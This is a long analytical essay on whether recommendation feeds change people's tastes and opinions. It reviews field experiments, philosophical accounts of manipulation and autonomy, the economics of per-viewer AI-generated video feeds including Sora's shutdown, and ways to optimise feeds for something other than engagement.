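*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, reports an experiment that comes closer to the full design. For two weeks in spring 2019, it covered 852,937 Spotify subscribers in seventeen countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. All saw a row called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. For about half, a neural network filled the row with ten podcasts chosen using their music history and demographic details. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their age group, gender and country. Spotify drew up both lists in advance and did not update them, so the system could not learn during the experiment.

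With personalised recommendations, 36% more people tried a podcast, and podcast streams per person rose by 29%. The whole increase in streams came from people who would not otherwise have listened to podcasts. Those who would have tried one anyway streamed very slightly fewer podcasts.

The researchers measured each listener's range with *Shannon entropy*, calculated from the share of listening that went to each of thirteen categories, such as comedy or true crime:

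entropy = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + … + s₁₃ ln s₁₃)

Someone who listens to only one category has an entropy of 0. An even split between two categories gives 0.69, and an even split between four gives 1.39. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personalised recommendations. The two groups weren't strictly comparable, because personalisation had brought in new listeners. But Holtz and colleagues estimate a similar fall, of 11.3%, for people who would have listened with or without it.

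Listeners became more different from one another. A measure of how far each listener's mix of categories differed from the average mix rose by 6%, from 0.710 to 0.753. For example, if personalisation turns four people who each listen to a bit of comedy and a bit of news into a comedy fan, a news fan, a sports fan and a true-crime fan, the group covers more categories even though each person covers fewer.

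Whether listening became narrower depends on who is counted. When the calculation includes everyone in the experiment, with people who heard no podcasts counted as zero, average entropy rose by 21% because more people listened to podcasts. A music fan who takes up a single true-crime podcast has more variety in her listening overall, although her podcast listening could hardly be less varied.

The personalised row also affected parts of the app where it did not appear, such as search and users' own libraries. Streams from those parts rose by 10%, and the entropy of that listening was 3% lower. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations can affect what people look for on their own. But someone who finds a show on the home screen may well use search to get the next episode, which could also explain the result.

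The researchers followed the same people for eleven weeks after the experiment. The differences between the groups shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared, on the home screen and elsewhere. So for these listeners, most of the effect came from the options they were shown.

The exposure was small, though, because the row offered ten podcasts for at most two weeks and disappeared as soon as someone played or followed any podcast. The amount of podcast content on the home screen also varied a lot in the following months, which makes the later comparisons harder to interpret. In Knight's model, a taste for an unfamiliar style can take years to form, and Holtz and colleagues say they could not measure the effects of long exposure.

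Personalisation does not always narrow what individuals consume. Holtz and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in which recommendations left each customer's range the same or slightly wider but made their choices more alike. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) lists further field studies that disagree, including one in which recommendations at the furniture retailer Wayfair widened the overall variety of sales. These studies differ in their algorithms, products and measures of variety, and any of these differences could affect the result.

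### Political opinions on X and on a copy of YouTube

Researchers have looked for lasting effects on political opinion more than on taste. In their seven-week experiment on X in 2023, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants about policy priorities, current events and well-being. For about half the participants, they also recorded which accounts each person followed. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between participants who switched feeds and those who kept their original feed.

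| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column, and none in the second, are statistically significant. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

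Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. Conservative posts made up 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one, and people who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would have been nine percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would still see those accounts. This complicates the measurement problem, because part of a lasting effect can come from the range of posts on offer, which the user has helped to shape.

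The evidence that the effect lasts is indirect, since no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again during the study. People who switched it off kept their opinions, which could mean either that the algorithm had changed their minds long before and the change had lasted, or that it had never changed their minds. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups, such as age and education, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. The effects also seem to have been concentrated among Republicans and independents.

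For the other large experiments, described in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site resembling YouTube and stocked it with real YouTube videos and recommendations. They tested 8,883 people across four studies. In the first three, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage, and came back a week later to watch videos on the subject. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations. For some participants, two of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others, three did.

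The slanted menu changed what people watched. Liberals who received it chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with the balanced menu, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Picking at random would have produced a difference of about 12 points. In one group of moderates, the slanted menu added more than seven minutes to sessions that averaged 23 minutes, and in another it shortened sessions by nearly five.

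The slanted menu hardly changed people's opinions. The researchers scored opinions from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and the studies were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably. Nearly all the effects were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were both in the third study and both towards conservative views: 0.03 among conservatives, and 0.05 among moderates who had begun with a conservative video. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to one person in five moving one step in the conservative direction on every five-point question.

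The questions were sensitive enough to detect persuasion. Whether moderates saw a liberal or a conservative video first affected their opinions, by two or three times the smallest effect of the menu that the studies could reliably detect. In the fourth study, the researchers chose the whole sequence and made some sequences steadily more extreme, but this didn't change attitudes substantially either.

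Liu, Hu and colleagues note that a single session can't rule out effects from months of viewing, or effects on a small, susceptible minority. They also measured opinions immediately after the session, so the experiments test whether a slanted menu persuades people but not whether the persuasion lasts. Still, a session lasted 23 minutes, while the median exposure in the persuasion experiments they reviewed was 101 seconds.

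Evidence about political opinions is only a partial guide to tastes. People hear about gun control from relatives, newspapers and politicians, and many would be embarrassed to change sides. Few people have similar reasons to defend their indifference to jazz, so a feed might change tastes more easily than opinions. But one new fact can change an opinion, while learning to like jazz may take dozens of hours of listening. The X experiment found that views on current events shifted but party loyalty did not, which suggests that some political attitudes change much more easily than others. None of these experiments measured what people enjoyed before and after a long period on different feeds, so whether feeds change tastes remains largely an open question.

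### When a changed taste is a harm

Even if a feed did change someone's tastes permanently, that would not in itself be a harm. A teacher who gets a class to love Shakespeare has changed the pupils' tastes, and a friend who lends someone records may do the same. Arielli (2018), in *Taste and the algorithm*, notes that people have always looked to critics, intellectuals and other tastemakers when choosing art. Anyone who objects to feeds changing tastes therefore needs a way to tell harmful influence from the ordinary kind.

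A woman might join a video app for its recipes and, after a year on a feed built to maximise viewing, spend her evenings watching celebrities quarrel. One way to judge the change is to ask whether she endorses it. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, bases this test on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting to watch a quarrel, and second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. Her new taste conflicts with the person she is trying to be if she wishes she didn't want to watch quarrels, but not if she is happy with the change.

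Brown argues that current feeds, by design, put users at odds with their second-order desires, which are their desires about what to want. On this view, the conflict arises because feeds rely on behaviour, which does not make clear whether users want to have the desires they act on.

The endorsement test fits the complaints of people who want to cut down, and it applies the same standard to teachers and feeds. But it relies on what the user thinks now, after a year on the feed. If the feed changed her standards along with her tastes, her approval is weak evidence that it respected her autonomy.

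Another test is whether the change came about by bypassing the person's judgement. Brown describes an account by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum in which manipulation is a hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities. Their example is a leaked Facebook strategy document about detecting when young people feel "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". An advertiser could use this information to reach them at those moments. Under this test, an influence can be objectionable even if the person later approves of the result.

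As it stands, though, the test is too broad. A child who comes to love the music her parents play has not weighed any reasons, and most tastes probably begin similarly. The test works better if it focuses on whether the feed exploits a weakness, for instance by saving the quarrels for times when the viewer is tired. Manipulation may not require secrecy either. Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even when they know about the influence and understand how it works.

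Susser and colleagues also say that manipulation steers people towards the manipulator's ends, which could serve as a separate test. It would distinguish a friend who recommends a band, usually hoping the listener will enjoy it, from a feed that maximises watch time by recommending whatever keeps her watching. But it might also count against piano teachers, who charge for lessons, and radio stations, which sell advertising. A company can also profit from a change that does its users good, as Pinterest may have done by rewarding its ranker for interesting people in something new. It seems more useful to ask whether the influence would have stopped if it had been bad for her. A good friend would stop recommending a band she had come to regret listening to, while a feed whose objective counts only engagement would keep recommending it as long as she stayed engaged.

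The remaining test compares her tastes with those she would have developed otherwise. The "safe shifts" of Carroll and colleagues are a version of this. Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning promising but the execution lacking, because some users welcome the changes a feed causes. A woman who discovered opera through the feed might have moved as far from her baseline as the woman who now watches quarrels. The comparison is useful for measuring how much a feed has influenced someone, but it can't show whether the influence was bad.

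### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin conclude that analysing causes will never be enough to separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Two people can undergo the same change for the same reason, and one can be grateful while the other resents it. They differ in what they want their own preferences to be, which Ashton and Franklin call *meta-preferences*. A recommender that lacks this information will either allow changes that people resent or prevent changes they want.

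One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them, because the dislike rules out so many dishes. A system that protected users' existing tastes would preserve this dislike. A guilty pleasure is different, because someone can be a little ashamed of enjoying a film without wanting to stop enjoying it. People also care how their preferences change. Someone might gladly acquire a taste for opera by taking a course, but object to acquiring it because a company had experimented on her.

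Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask permission before showing items that would change a user's tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also tell a user what it has inferred about her, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let her say whether the inference is right. But a system can ask permission for a change only if it can predict the change, which is hard. Even in the simulations of Carroll and colleagues, the network's estimates understated how far users had been led from their original tastes. The user may also be unable to judge whether she wants the change, since someone who has never enjoyed opera has little idea what enjoying it would be like.

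Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first, and then change her preferences with her full approval. They reply that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. A burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch, but it is unlikely to change her wish to be healthy. A serious illness might change that wish, however, and the researchers leave open how easily a feed could. Appealing to what she wants her meta-preferences to be doesn't solve the problem, because a recommender could change that too.

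Recording people's preferences before they have spent long on a feed would help a little, but it would not settle whether their earlier or later preferences should count. A man who despised opera at twenty and loves it at forty, for example, has good reason to ignore his earlier opinion.

Randomly assigning people to feeds could help more. Suppose 70% of people on one feed approve of their taste for celebrity quarrels, compared with 30% of similar people on another feed who watch just as many. The first feed would then have partly caused the approval, so its owner could not fairly cite it as independent evidence that users are happy with how their tastes have changed. This would not prove that the approval is mistaken, since people also come to approve of opera by getting to know it.

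### Aesthetic autonomy

A feed might also damage a person's autonomy without giving her any taste she regrets. Streaming services offer recommendations to help people choose from the vast quantity of music and film now available. The philosopher Anthony Cross argues in the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism* that people who rely too heavily on these recommendations can lose some of their aesthetic autonomy, which is roughly the capacity to judge and choose for oneself what is worth watching or hearing. He also argues that they explore less and end up less satisfied.

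Cross attributes this to systems optimised to captivate, which recommend things that are immediately attractive and take no effort to enjoy. Over time, this reshapes people's "aesthetic personalities" in ways that tie them to the platform. Someone might pass the endorsement test, because she likes every song in her playlist and has no wish to like anything else, but have stopped exercising her own judgement.

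*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* presents a theory in which a provider can keep a consumer from reconsidering what she likes, even if her tastes never change. The provider keeps selling her combinations of goods that turn out exactly as she expects, so nothing prompts her to reconsider. The paper mentions Netflix as a modern case where one company controls recommendation, distribution and, increasingly, production.

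Jonathan Gingerich, a lecturer in the philosophy of law, argues that AI-driven recommendations threaten "cultural democracy", meaning democratic control over the values and ways of life that circulate in a society. He argues that they do this by weakening people's direct and spontaneous engagement with a diverse culture. Measuring the variety of what a whole population consumes could miss this effect. In the Spotify results, listeners became more different from one another, but each heard a smaller range of categories.

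Defenders of recommenders can reply that the same systems widen people's tastes. Arielli describes them as tools that can help people understand and refine what they like, but adds that platforms choose the criteria with consumption in mind. *The Dilemma Between Euphoria and Freedom in Recommendation Algorithms* (Brusseau, 2025) describes a conception of freedom in which recommenders would promote unfamiliar interests instead of satisfying existing ones.

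Brown gives the example of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". Another philosopher, Casey Doyle, objects that people who let algorithms tell them about their own minds are no longer making up their minds for themselves. Brown answers that the recommendations prompted House to ask a question that only she could answer, so she did not simply defer to them.

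This kind of self-discovery is risky because users seldom know why they are seeing something. Brown imagines a progressive Muslim woman in London whose feed is full of content for conservative Muslims. The woman concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, but she may be seeing the content because of the neighbourhood she lives in.

Critics and defenders may both overestimate how much recommenders control. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* attributes 80% of nearly 97 billion hours of Netflix viewing to recommendations. But that figure records where people found titles, many of which they might have looked for anyway. The book *Netflix Recommends* challenges the assumption that recommenders are effective and widely used for choosing films. *Contingent Discoverability* (2026), based on a national survey of 1,501 people, also disputes that algorithms largely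 override viewers' autonomy, and counts browsing and searching among the ways people find things to watch.

People may broaden their tastes by choosing for themselves. Holtz and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of Spotify's records, which found that the music people chose was more varied than the music the algorithm chose for them. Listeners whose range widened over time also moved away from algorithmic listening. The analysis was observational, so it can't show whether the algorithm had been limiting their range or whether people who were already growing curious stopped relying on it.

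## Feeds made of content generated for each viewer

Spotify and Netflix can influence people's tastes only with music and films that somebody has already made. If the clip a viewer would most enjoy doesn't exist, a recommender can only show the closest one available. A generated feed could include a clip made to match that viewer's tastes, so some people expect it to hold attention far better than any current feed.

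### Karpathy's argument

Karpathy forecast in 2025 that video generators would be far stronger optimisers than platforms that select existing videos. He was responding to Veo 3, a Google model that generates short videos. His forecast depends on generation being *differentiable*, meaning engineers can calculate how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers would change the video. If they can also calculate how changes to the video would affect a score, they can adjust the network to raise that score.

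The potential gain from generating videos for each viewer is large because even a huge library contains few of the possible videos. If a viewer's enjoyment depends on twenty properties of a clip, such as its pace, setting and type of humour, and each property has five possible values, a library would need about 95 trillion clips to cover every combination. In practice, libraries fall short by less than this, because creators already concentrate on combinations that people like, and the viewer may not care about most of the twenty properties.

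The weak point is the score, because engineers have no equation for how a change in a video affects the person watching it. They can learn from the viewer's actual reactions by trial and error, which is slow, or train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict those reactions and adjust the generator to raise the prediction. With a reward model, the generator is optimising a prediction of engagement, which may be wrong, rather than optimising videos "directly" against engagement, as Karpathy describes.

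The Algorithmic Bridge goes further than Karpathy, claiming that a dedicated network could make something ten or a hundred times more addictive than anything people can now imagine. It's unclear what these multiples mean, since even twelve hours of viewing a day would be only four times the current three hours.

In *Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues (2025) argue that generative models will soon adapt content to a viewer within seconds of her reaction. If companies use such models to maximise engagement, the researchers expect the result, which they call "digital heroin", to cause compulsive use on a new scale and to do the most harm to adolescents and other vulnerable people.

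The paper draws on clinical observations of social media addiction and on neuroscientific studies of dopamine and feedback. This evidence concerns existing media, so applying it to generated feeds is an inference. Even for existing feeds, the evidence is too weak to support the comparison with heroin. Ebster's review of short-video research found insufficient evidence of extreme dopamine effects, and many participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were content with how much they used their phones. But the argument about faster feedback could be right even if the comparison with heroin is wrong.

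Khraishi and colleagues want governments to oversee these systems much as they control addictive substances, particularly for minors. They propose a legal label for "designated addictive systems", outside audits, age-based protections, and design features that make continued use take more effort. They also ask machine-learning researchers to write design guidelines and work with public health experts before such products become common.

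### What a viewer's reactions reveal

The feared system would be a loop that records a viewer's reaction to a clip, updates the reward model, uses it to change what the generator makes, and shows her the result. Each step limits how well the loop can work.

Suppose the feed shows a viewer a ten-second clip of a dog on a skateboard, with quick cuts and a brass band, and she skips it after four seconds. The system records the four seconds, but this doesn't show whether the dog, the cuts or the band put her off. An ordinary platform can learn more about the clip by showing it to thousands of other people. If every clip has only one viewer, the system has to learn by comparing different clips that share some property.

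This takes many clips when the effect is small. Suppose brass music lowers her chance of finishing a clip from 55% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, the system would need to show her about 1,600 clips with brass and 1,600 without. At 90 minutes a day, or 540 ten-second clips, that would take about six days. The same clips could test other properties at the same time, but her mood and tastes might change during the test.

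The system can learn faster by using other people's reactions, which works best for reactions that most people share. It would therefore learn that nearly everybody keeps watching when something is about to fall over sooner than it would learn that a particular viewer dislikes brass music. Its first big gains would probably come from features that hold almost anyone's attention, so the feed could be very hard to stop watching without being especially personal.

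More detailed measurements would help. A camera that tracked how a viewer's pupils widen could record many reactions during a single clip, whereas a skip gives the system only one.

### How the reward model misleads the generator

Because a reward model makes errors, a system that searches for the highest predicted score will tend to find clips that the model overrates. Ordinary feeds have this problem too, but a generator can produce as many candidates as the company will pay for, including ones unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

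Suppose the appeal of generated clips to a viewer averages 50, with a standard deviation of 5. For each slot in the feed, the system generates many candidates and shows her the one with the highest predicted appeal. If appeal and the prediction errors both follow a bell curve, the average results are as follows.

| Typical error of the reward model | Candidates per slot | Predicted appeal of the chosen clip | Actual appeal |
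|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 78.0 | 55.6 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 93.1 | 58.6 |
| 5 | 100 | 67.7 | 58.9 |

In this example, generating a hundred times as many candidates raises the predicted score by fifteen points but real appeal by only three. Halving the reward model's error, so that it predicts the viewer's tastes more accurately, raises real appeal slightly more without generating any extra videos.

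The loop can correct some of these errors, because her actual reaction to an overrated clip becomes new training data. But it can correct only errors that show up in the recorded reactions, so if the reward model predicts her watch time perfectly and she regrets watching, the system has no error to learn from.

### Changing the generator without making it repetitive

The system could use the reward model's predictions to rewrite the generator's instructions, for example to specify a slower pace or a different subject after a run of skipped clips. This method takes the least computing. The system could also generate several clips and pick the best, as in the table. Retraining the generator's network is the most powerful method, but doing so for each viewer would take a lot of computing, and one viewer's reactions provide little training data. A company would more plausibly retrain one generator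 on everyone's reactions and use instructions to adapt it to each person.

Retraining tends to make the output repetitive. Suppose a generator makes three kinds of clip in equal numbers, and the reward model scores them 60, 58 and 55. The way to get the highest average score is to make only the first kind, even though she likes the second almost as much. Engineers usually counter this by penalising the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. With a standard form of the penalty, the best mix is

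new share ∝ original share × e^(score / *t*)

where *t* is the strength of the penalty. When *t* is 5, the three kinds make up 49%, 33% and 18% of the output. When *t* is 1, the first kind makes up 88%, the second 12% and the third less than 1%. A weak penalty therefore turns a difference of two points into a feed with very little variety.

The penalty preserves some variety, but it doesn't account for what the viewer has just seen. To deal with satiation, the reward model would need her recent history as an input, so that it predicts a lower score for a third cooking clip after she has watched two.

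A generator might handle the slower kind of boredom better than a recommender, though. If people are most curious about things moderately different from what they already know, a listener may need something halfway between indie rock and free jazz that perhaps no musician has recorded. A generator could make a series of such pieces, each a step further from what the listener knows. It would do so only if its reward covered a long enough period to include the listener's later enjoyment.

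### Delay and cost

The system described by Khraishi and colleagues depends on a feedback loop that lasts seconds. OpenAI's video generator Sora took minutes to make a clip of at most 25 seconds, according to the news report *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. If generation takes three minutes and each clip lasts ten seconds, a viewer will watch eighteen other clips before she sees one that takes account of her latest reaction. The system could start making the next clips early to avoid a pause, but it would not yet know how she had reacted to the previous ones. Faster generators would shorten this delay.

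Cost is the bigger obstacle. Outlook Respawn's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora AI Video App* puts the cost of making one Sora clip at $1.30, though this figure should be treated as a rough estimate. At that price, making 540 new clips a day for one viewer would cost about $700 a day.

For comparison, Meta reported $60.4 billion in revenue from its apps in the second quarter of 2026 and 3.6 billion daily users, or about 18 cents per user per day. To make 540 clips for 18 cents, a company would have to cut the cost of a clip by a factor of nearly 4,000, and even then it would have nothing left for other expenses. If it generated a hundred candidates for each slot, the cost would have to fall by another factor of a hundred.

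Costs may well fall a long way, and a company can also avoid much of the expense. It could generate one clip in twenty and fill the rest of the feed with human videos. It could also show each generated clip to 4,000 people with similar tastes, which would cut the cost per viewing by a factor of 4,000. Sharing clips this way would also solve part of the data problem, since each clip would get thousands of reactions. But the clips would no longer be made for one person, and the feed would work much like an ordinary one filled with machine-made videos.

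### Where parts of the loop already exist

Advertising is a natural place for the loop to appear first, because a company can show the same advertisement to many people and a click or purchase is worth far more to it than ten seconds of viewing. In July 2026 Meta told investors that it had introduced a tool that uses data on how advertisements perform to guide an advertiser's next ones. Its new image model can examine and improve its own work to produce better variations. More than nine million small businesses use at least one of Meta's AI tools for making advertisements. Zuckerberg said the feedback on the image model was great but gave no measured effect. These remarks show that companies are building the loop for advertising, but not how much more persuasive it makes the advertisements.

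Chatbots already make content for one person on demand, because text takes much less computing power to generate than video. In Reddit posts about being unable to stop using chatbots, people describe getting exactly what they want with almost no effort, and some describe escaping into role-play. These people already think they have a problem, so their posts don't show how common the problem is. Chatbot users also type what they want in each message, which gives the system far more information than skipping an item in a feed does, but takes more effort.

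### Sora's rise and fall

The largest public test of a feed of AI-made video was the Sora app, which OpenAI released for iPhones on 30 September 2025. Users described a video, and the app made it for them to share in a feed. They could also put themselves into videos. The app reached a million downloads within five days despite being invitation-only, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot*.

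RCTV's *Sora Shutdown* reports that Sora's downloads peaked at 3.33 million in November and fell to 1.13 million in February. The peak was partly due to the release of an Android version that month, which added 1.4 million downloads. iPhone downloads fell from nearly 2.7 million in the first month to 1.9 million in November and 1.5 million in December, according to Sherwood News.

Downloads are a poor measure of whether a feed bores people, because they count only new users. They can fall once everyone curious has the app, even if they all use it every night. Figures on continued use are more relevant, and they were also weak. Sora's daily users reached about a million soon after launch, then fell to around 500,000 and never recovered, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The blogger Dailey cites an estimate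 by the research firm Sensor Tower that in early December people spent an average of 13 minutes a day on Sora and 90 on TikTok.

The worst figures are for retention. RCTV reports that only 2% of users came back after seven days and 1% after thirty, citing Sensor Tower data that a partner at the investment firm a16z published. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the others. RCTV's February figure and the monthly counts in Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* add up to about 10.7 million downloads. If 1% of the people who downloaded the app opened it on a typical day a month or more later, that would be just over 100,000 people.

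Sora probably had several times that many users. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) reports that Sensor Tower itself counted 4.7 million monthly users in March. The 1% figure may describe only the earliest users, many of whom probably came out of curiosity, and the daily counts may include people who used the website. Most people who tried Sora evidently didn't make a habit of it, but the share who did is uncertain.

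RCTV concludes that AI video generation doesn't create habits, because people use it for particular projects and not to fill spare moments. That may be true of making videos, which takes some effort and at least a vague idea, but it doesn't follow that watching them can't become a habit, and Sora was designed largely around making them. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the developers say they optimised the app for creation over consumption. After the launch, Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* similarly described the app as "less about consumption and more about creation". The developers also recount that when they tested the feature for putting oneself into videos, it took over their internal feed within days. Part of the appeal was therefore seeing oneself and one's friends, which could fade once people had shared the obvious jokes.

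OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, partly because its use was falling. Sora was also losing about $1 million a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. At $1.30 a clip, that amount would pay for only about one and a half clips a day for each of 500,000 users, so a feed with hundreds of new clips per person would have been far too expensive. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and it moved Sora's share to a new model for coding and business products. Sora had fallen behind its competitors too, and its best version was nineteenth on one ranking of video generators.

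The app also caused legal trouble. The estates of celebrities complained about unauthorised videos of them, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* notes that closing Sora removed a category of copyright and safety risk before OpenAI's possible stock market listing. The closure also ended a planned $1 billion investment by Disney, which had agreed to license more than 200 of its characters. According to a source in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, no money had been paid.

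A more popular app might have survived these problems, so the decline in use still matters. It is good evidence that the novelty of AI video, even with realistic pictures and a huge launch, is not enough to keep people coming back. It is much weaker evidence against Karpathy's forecast. Sora's users made videos by typing requests, and other people watched them in a shared feed. The app did not generate a new clip for each viewer in response to their last swipe. Its feed was closer to TikTok's, but with AI-made videos and far fewer of them.

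Some people were still interested in making AI videos. Kling, a video generator owned by Kuaishou, had 7.8 million monthly users in March 2026, more than Sora, and its weekly users rose 4% in the week after OpenAI's announcement, according to Bloomberg. But Kling's users mainly use it to make videos, so its growth is weak evidence of whether people want to scroll through them.

### Vibes and AI videos in ordinary feeds

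Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-made videos with tools for making more, in the same month as the Sora app. Zuckerberg said on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), on 29 October, that "retention is looking good so far" and that use was growing quickly every week. He gave no retention figure, and Vibes was only about a month old, an age at which Sora had also looked like a success.

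Li added on the same call that people were generating more than ten times as many images and videos in the Meta AI app as before Vibes launched. That figure counts what people made, so it could rise even if nobody finished watching any of it.

Neither Zuckerberg nor Li mentioned Vibes in their opening remarks to investors in July 2026. It may have disappointed them, or they may only have had newer products to promote. By then Zuckerberg had become more ambitious about AI-made content in general. In October 2025 he had described it as a third large body of material for Meta's feeds, after posts from friends and posts from creators. In July 2026 he said Meta's new image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" and make its services much more engaging.

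Putting generated clips into Facebook and Instagram would avoid several of Sora's difficulties. People already open those apps out of habit or to see their friends, so the clips wouldn't have to attract an audience. The ranker could show a generated clip only when it was predicted to do better than the available human-made videos, and a viewer who disliked it could swipe past it. Meta could also start with a few generated clips and add more as costs fell.

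An increase in time spent on Instagram would not show that people enjoy AI-made videos, since better ranking of human-made videos could also cause it. Meta could find out by removing AI-generated clips from the feeds of randomly chosen users for several months, then comparing those users with everyone else on how often they came back and how satisfied they said they were. To test Karpathy's forecast, Meta would need another group of users for whom the system generated clips individually and adjusted them after every reaction.

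## Changing the objective, by design and by law

A generator trained to raise watch time has the same fault as a recommender trained to do so, since neither takes account of whether the viewer is glad she watched. A company could correct this by changing what its system optimises for. Cunningham and colleagues describe a day-long workshop at which 18 people from platforms, universities and a research institute tried to agree on what companies know about making this change. They saw a lot of unrealised potential in signals other than engagement, but thought many platforms faced the same obstacles, such as scarce or poor data and complicated trade-offs. Because these conclusions came from discussion and partly from personal experience, the paper is better evidence of what companies find difficult than of how much users would gain.

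### Predicting survey answers

The most direct remedy is to ask some viewers whether a clip was worth their time, train a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and include the predictions in the ranking formula. YouTube does much the same with its star ratings.

Few people answer, though. When a model has little data on a clip, it has to predict that the clip is about as satisfying as average, so its predictions for good and bad clips are too similar. Suppose 70% of viewers say yes to a typical clip, and a clip's score is its expected viewing time in seconds plus 50 times the chance that a viewer says yes.

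| | Expected viewing | True chance of a yes | Score using the true chance | Predicted chance of a yes | Score using the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 30 seconds | 50% | 55 | 68% | 64 |
| Clip B | 20 seconds | 90% | 65 | 72% | 56 |

Clip B should come first, but the model's cautious predictions put clip A first. Viewing time still decides the order, even though the company has added satisfaction to its formula. A satisfaction weight above 250 would put clip B first, but prediction errors would then count at least five times as much.

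The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 700,000 of a clip's million viewers are glad they watched it. If 2% of them answer the survey and only 1% of the others do, 82% of the answers will be positive instead of 70%, and surveying ten times as many people would not help. The ranking would stay the same if this raised every clip's score equally. But the survey is meant to find the regrets of people who swipe on impulse, and they are probably the least likely to stop and answer.

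Surveys about single clips capture regret better than boredom. Unless the model takes recent viewing into account, it predicts the same answer for a cooking clip whether it is the viewer's first of the evening or her sixth. Asking whether the last half hour was well spent would cover both problems, but it produces one answer for perhaps a hundred clips. Neither kind of survey does much about taste change, because a viewer whose feed has given her a taste for celebrity quarrels may sincerely rate them highly.

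### Judging a ranking by use over months

Companies can measure retention without a survey, since software records every visit. A company can compare versions of its ranking formula and keep whichever brings more people back. It can also reward behaviour that tends to come before heavier use, as Pinterest does.

In Facebook's experiment, its quality controls reduced use at first but eventually increased it, which shows how much the length of a test can affect the result. Other changes of objective have increased returning users only slightly, by less than 1% in the trials by Zou and colleagues and by Pinterest.

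Suppose a quality control reduces use by 1% at first, and the effect then improves by a tenth of a percentage point each month. Use returns to its old level after ten months, and the company has made up the lost use after twenty, but if it decided after one month, it would drop the control.

Small gains in retention are also hard to detect. If half of all users return in a given week, a company needs about 16 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 50.05%. Only the largest platforms can run such tests, and even they can't run many at once.

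Habit also raises retention. Allcott and colleagues found that using social media now makes people use it more later, so a feed that gets people to watch more this month could bring them back more often next month, whether or not they are better off. A company that optimises for retention therefore has a reason to prevent boredom only when it would drive people away. It has some reason to reduce regret, but it also gains if users develop tastes that are easy to satisfy, so optimising for retention could worsen the change in tastes.

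### What a return visit reveals

A more ambitious idea is to use return visits to infer what a person wants on reflection. It relies on Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that people keep watching on impulse but use considered judgement when deciding whether to open the app.

Suppose a viewer watches 60 clips on evenings when her feed is mostly celebrity gossip, and opens the app the next day 50% of the time. On evenings when it is mostly science, she watches 40 clips and comes back 60% of the time. A system that maximised that evening's viewing would show her gossip. Adding the predicted chance of a next-day return to the score might lead the system to show her science instead.

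To be confident that the science caused the extra visits, the company would have to vary the mix at random. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% in one viewer would take nearly 770 evenings, or more than two years, during which her tastes might change. So the company would have to combine her records with other people's. It would then learn what brings similar people back, which may not be what she would choose.

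Some visits also come from habit or fear of missing out rather than a considered choice. A company could turn off notifications for randomly chosen users and see which content still brings them back, but this would not identify people who open the app automatically, or the students in the study by Bursztyn and colleagues who use Instagram mainly for fear of missing out. If one of these students returns to check on her friends, the system could attribute her visit to the clips it showed her the night before.

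Where the assumption holds, this method should reduce regret, and it might also reduce the boredom that people remember the next day. It does not protect against changes in taste, because a viewer who has come to love watching quarrels will return for them even after careful thought.

### Feeds that take written instructions

Instagram and Facebook have features that let people adjust what they see by typing what they want, which avoids much of this guesswork. A user might write "less celebrity gossip, more woodworking". A language model can match the request to posts by topic and tone, and the ranker can raise or lower those posts' scores.

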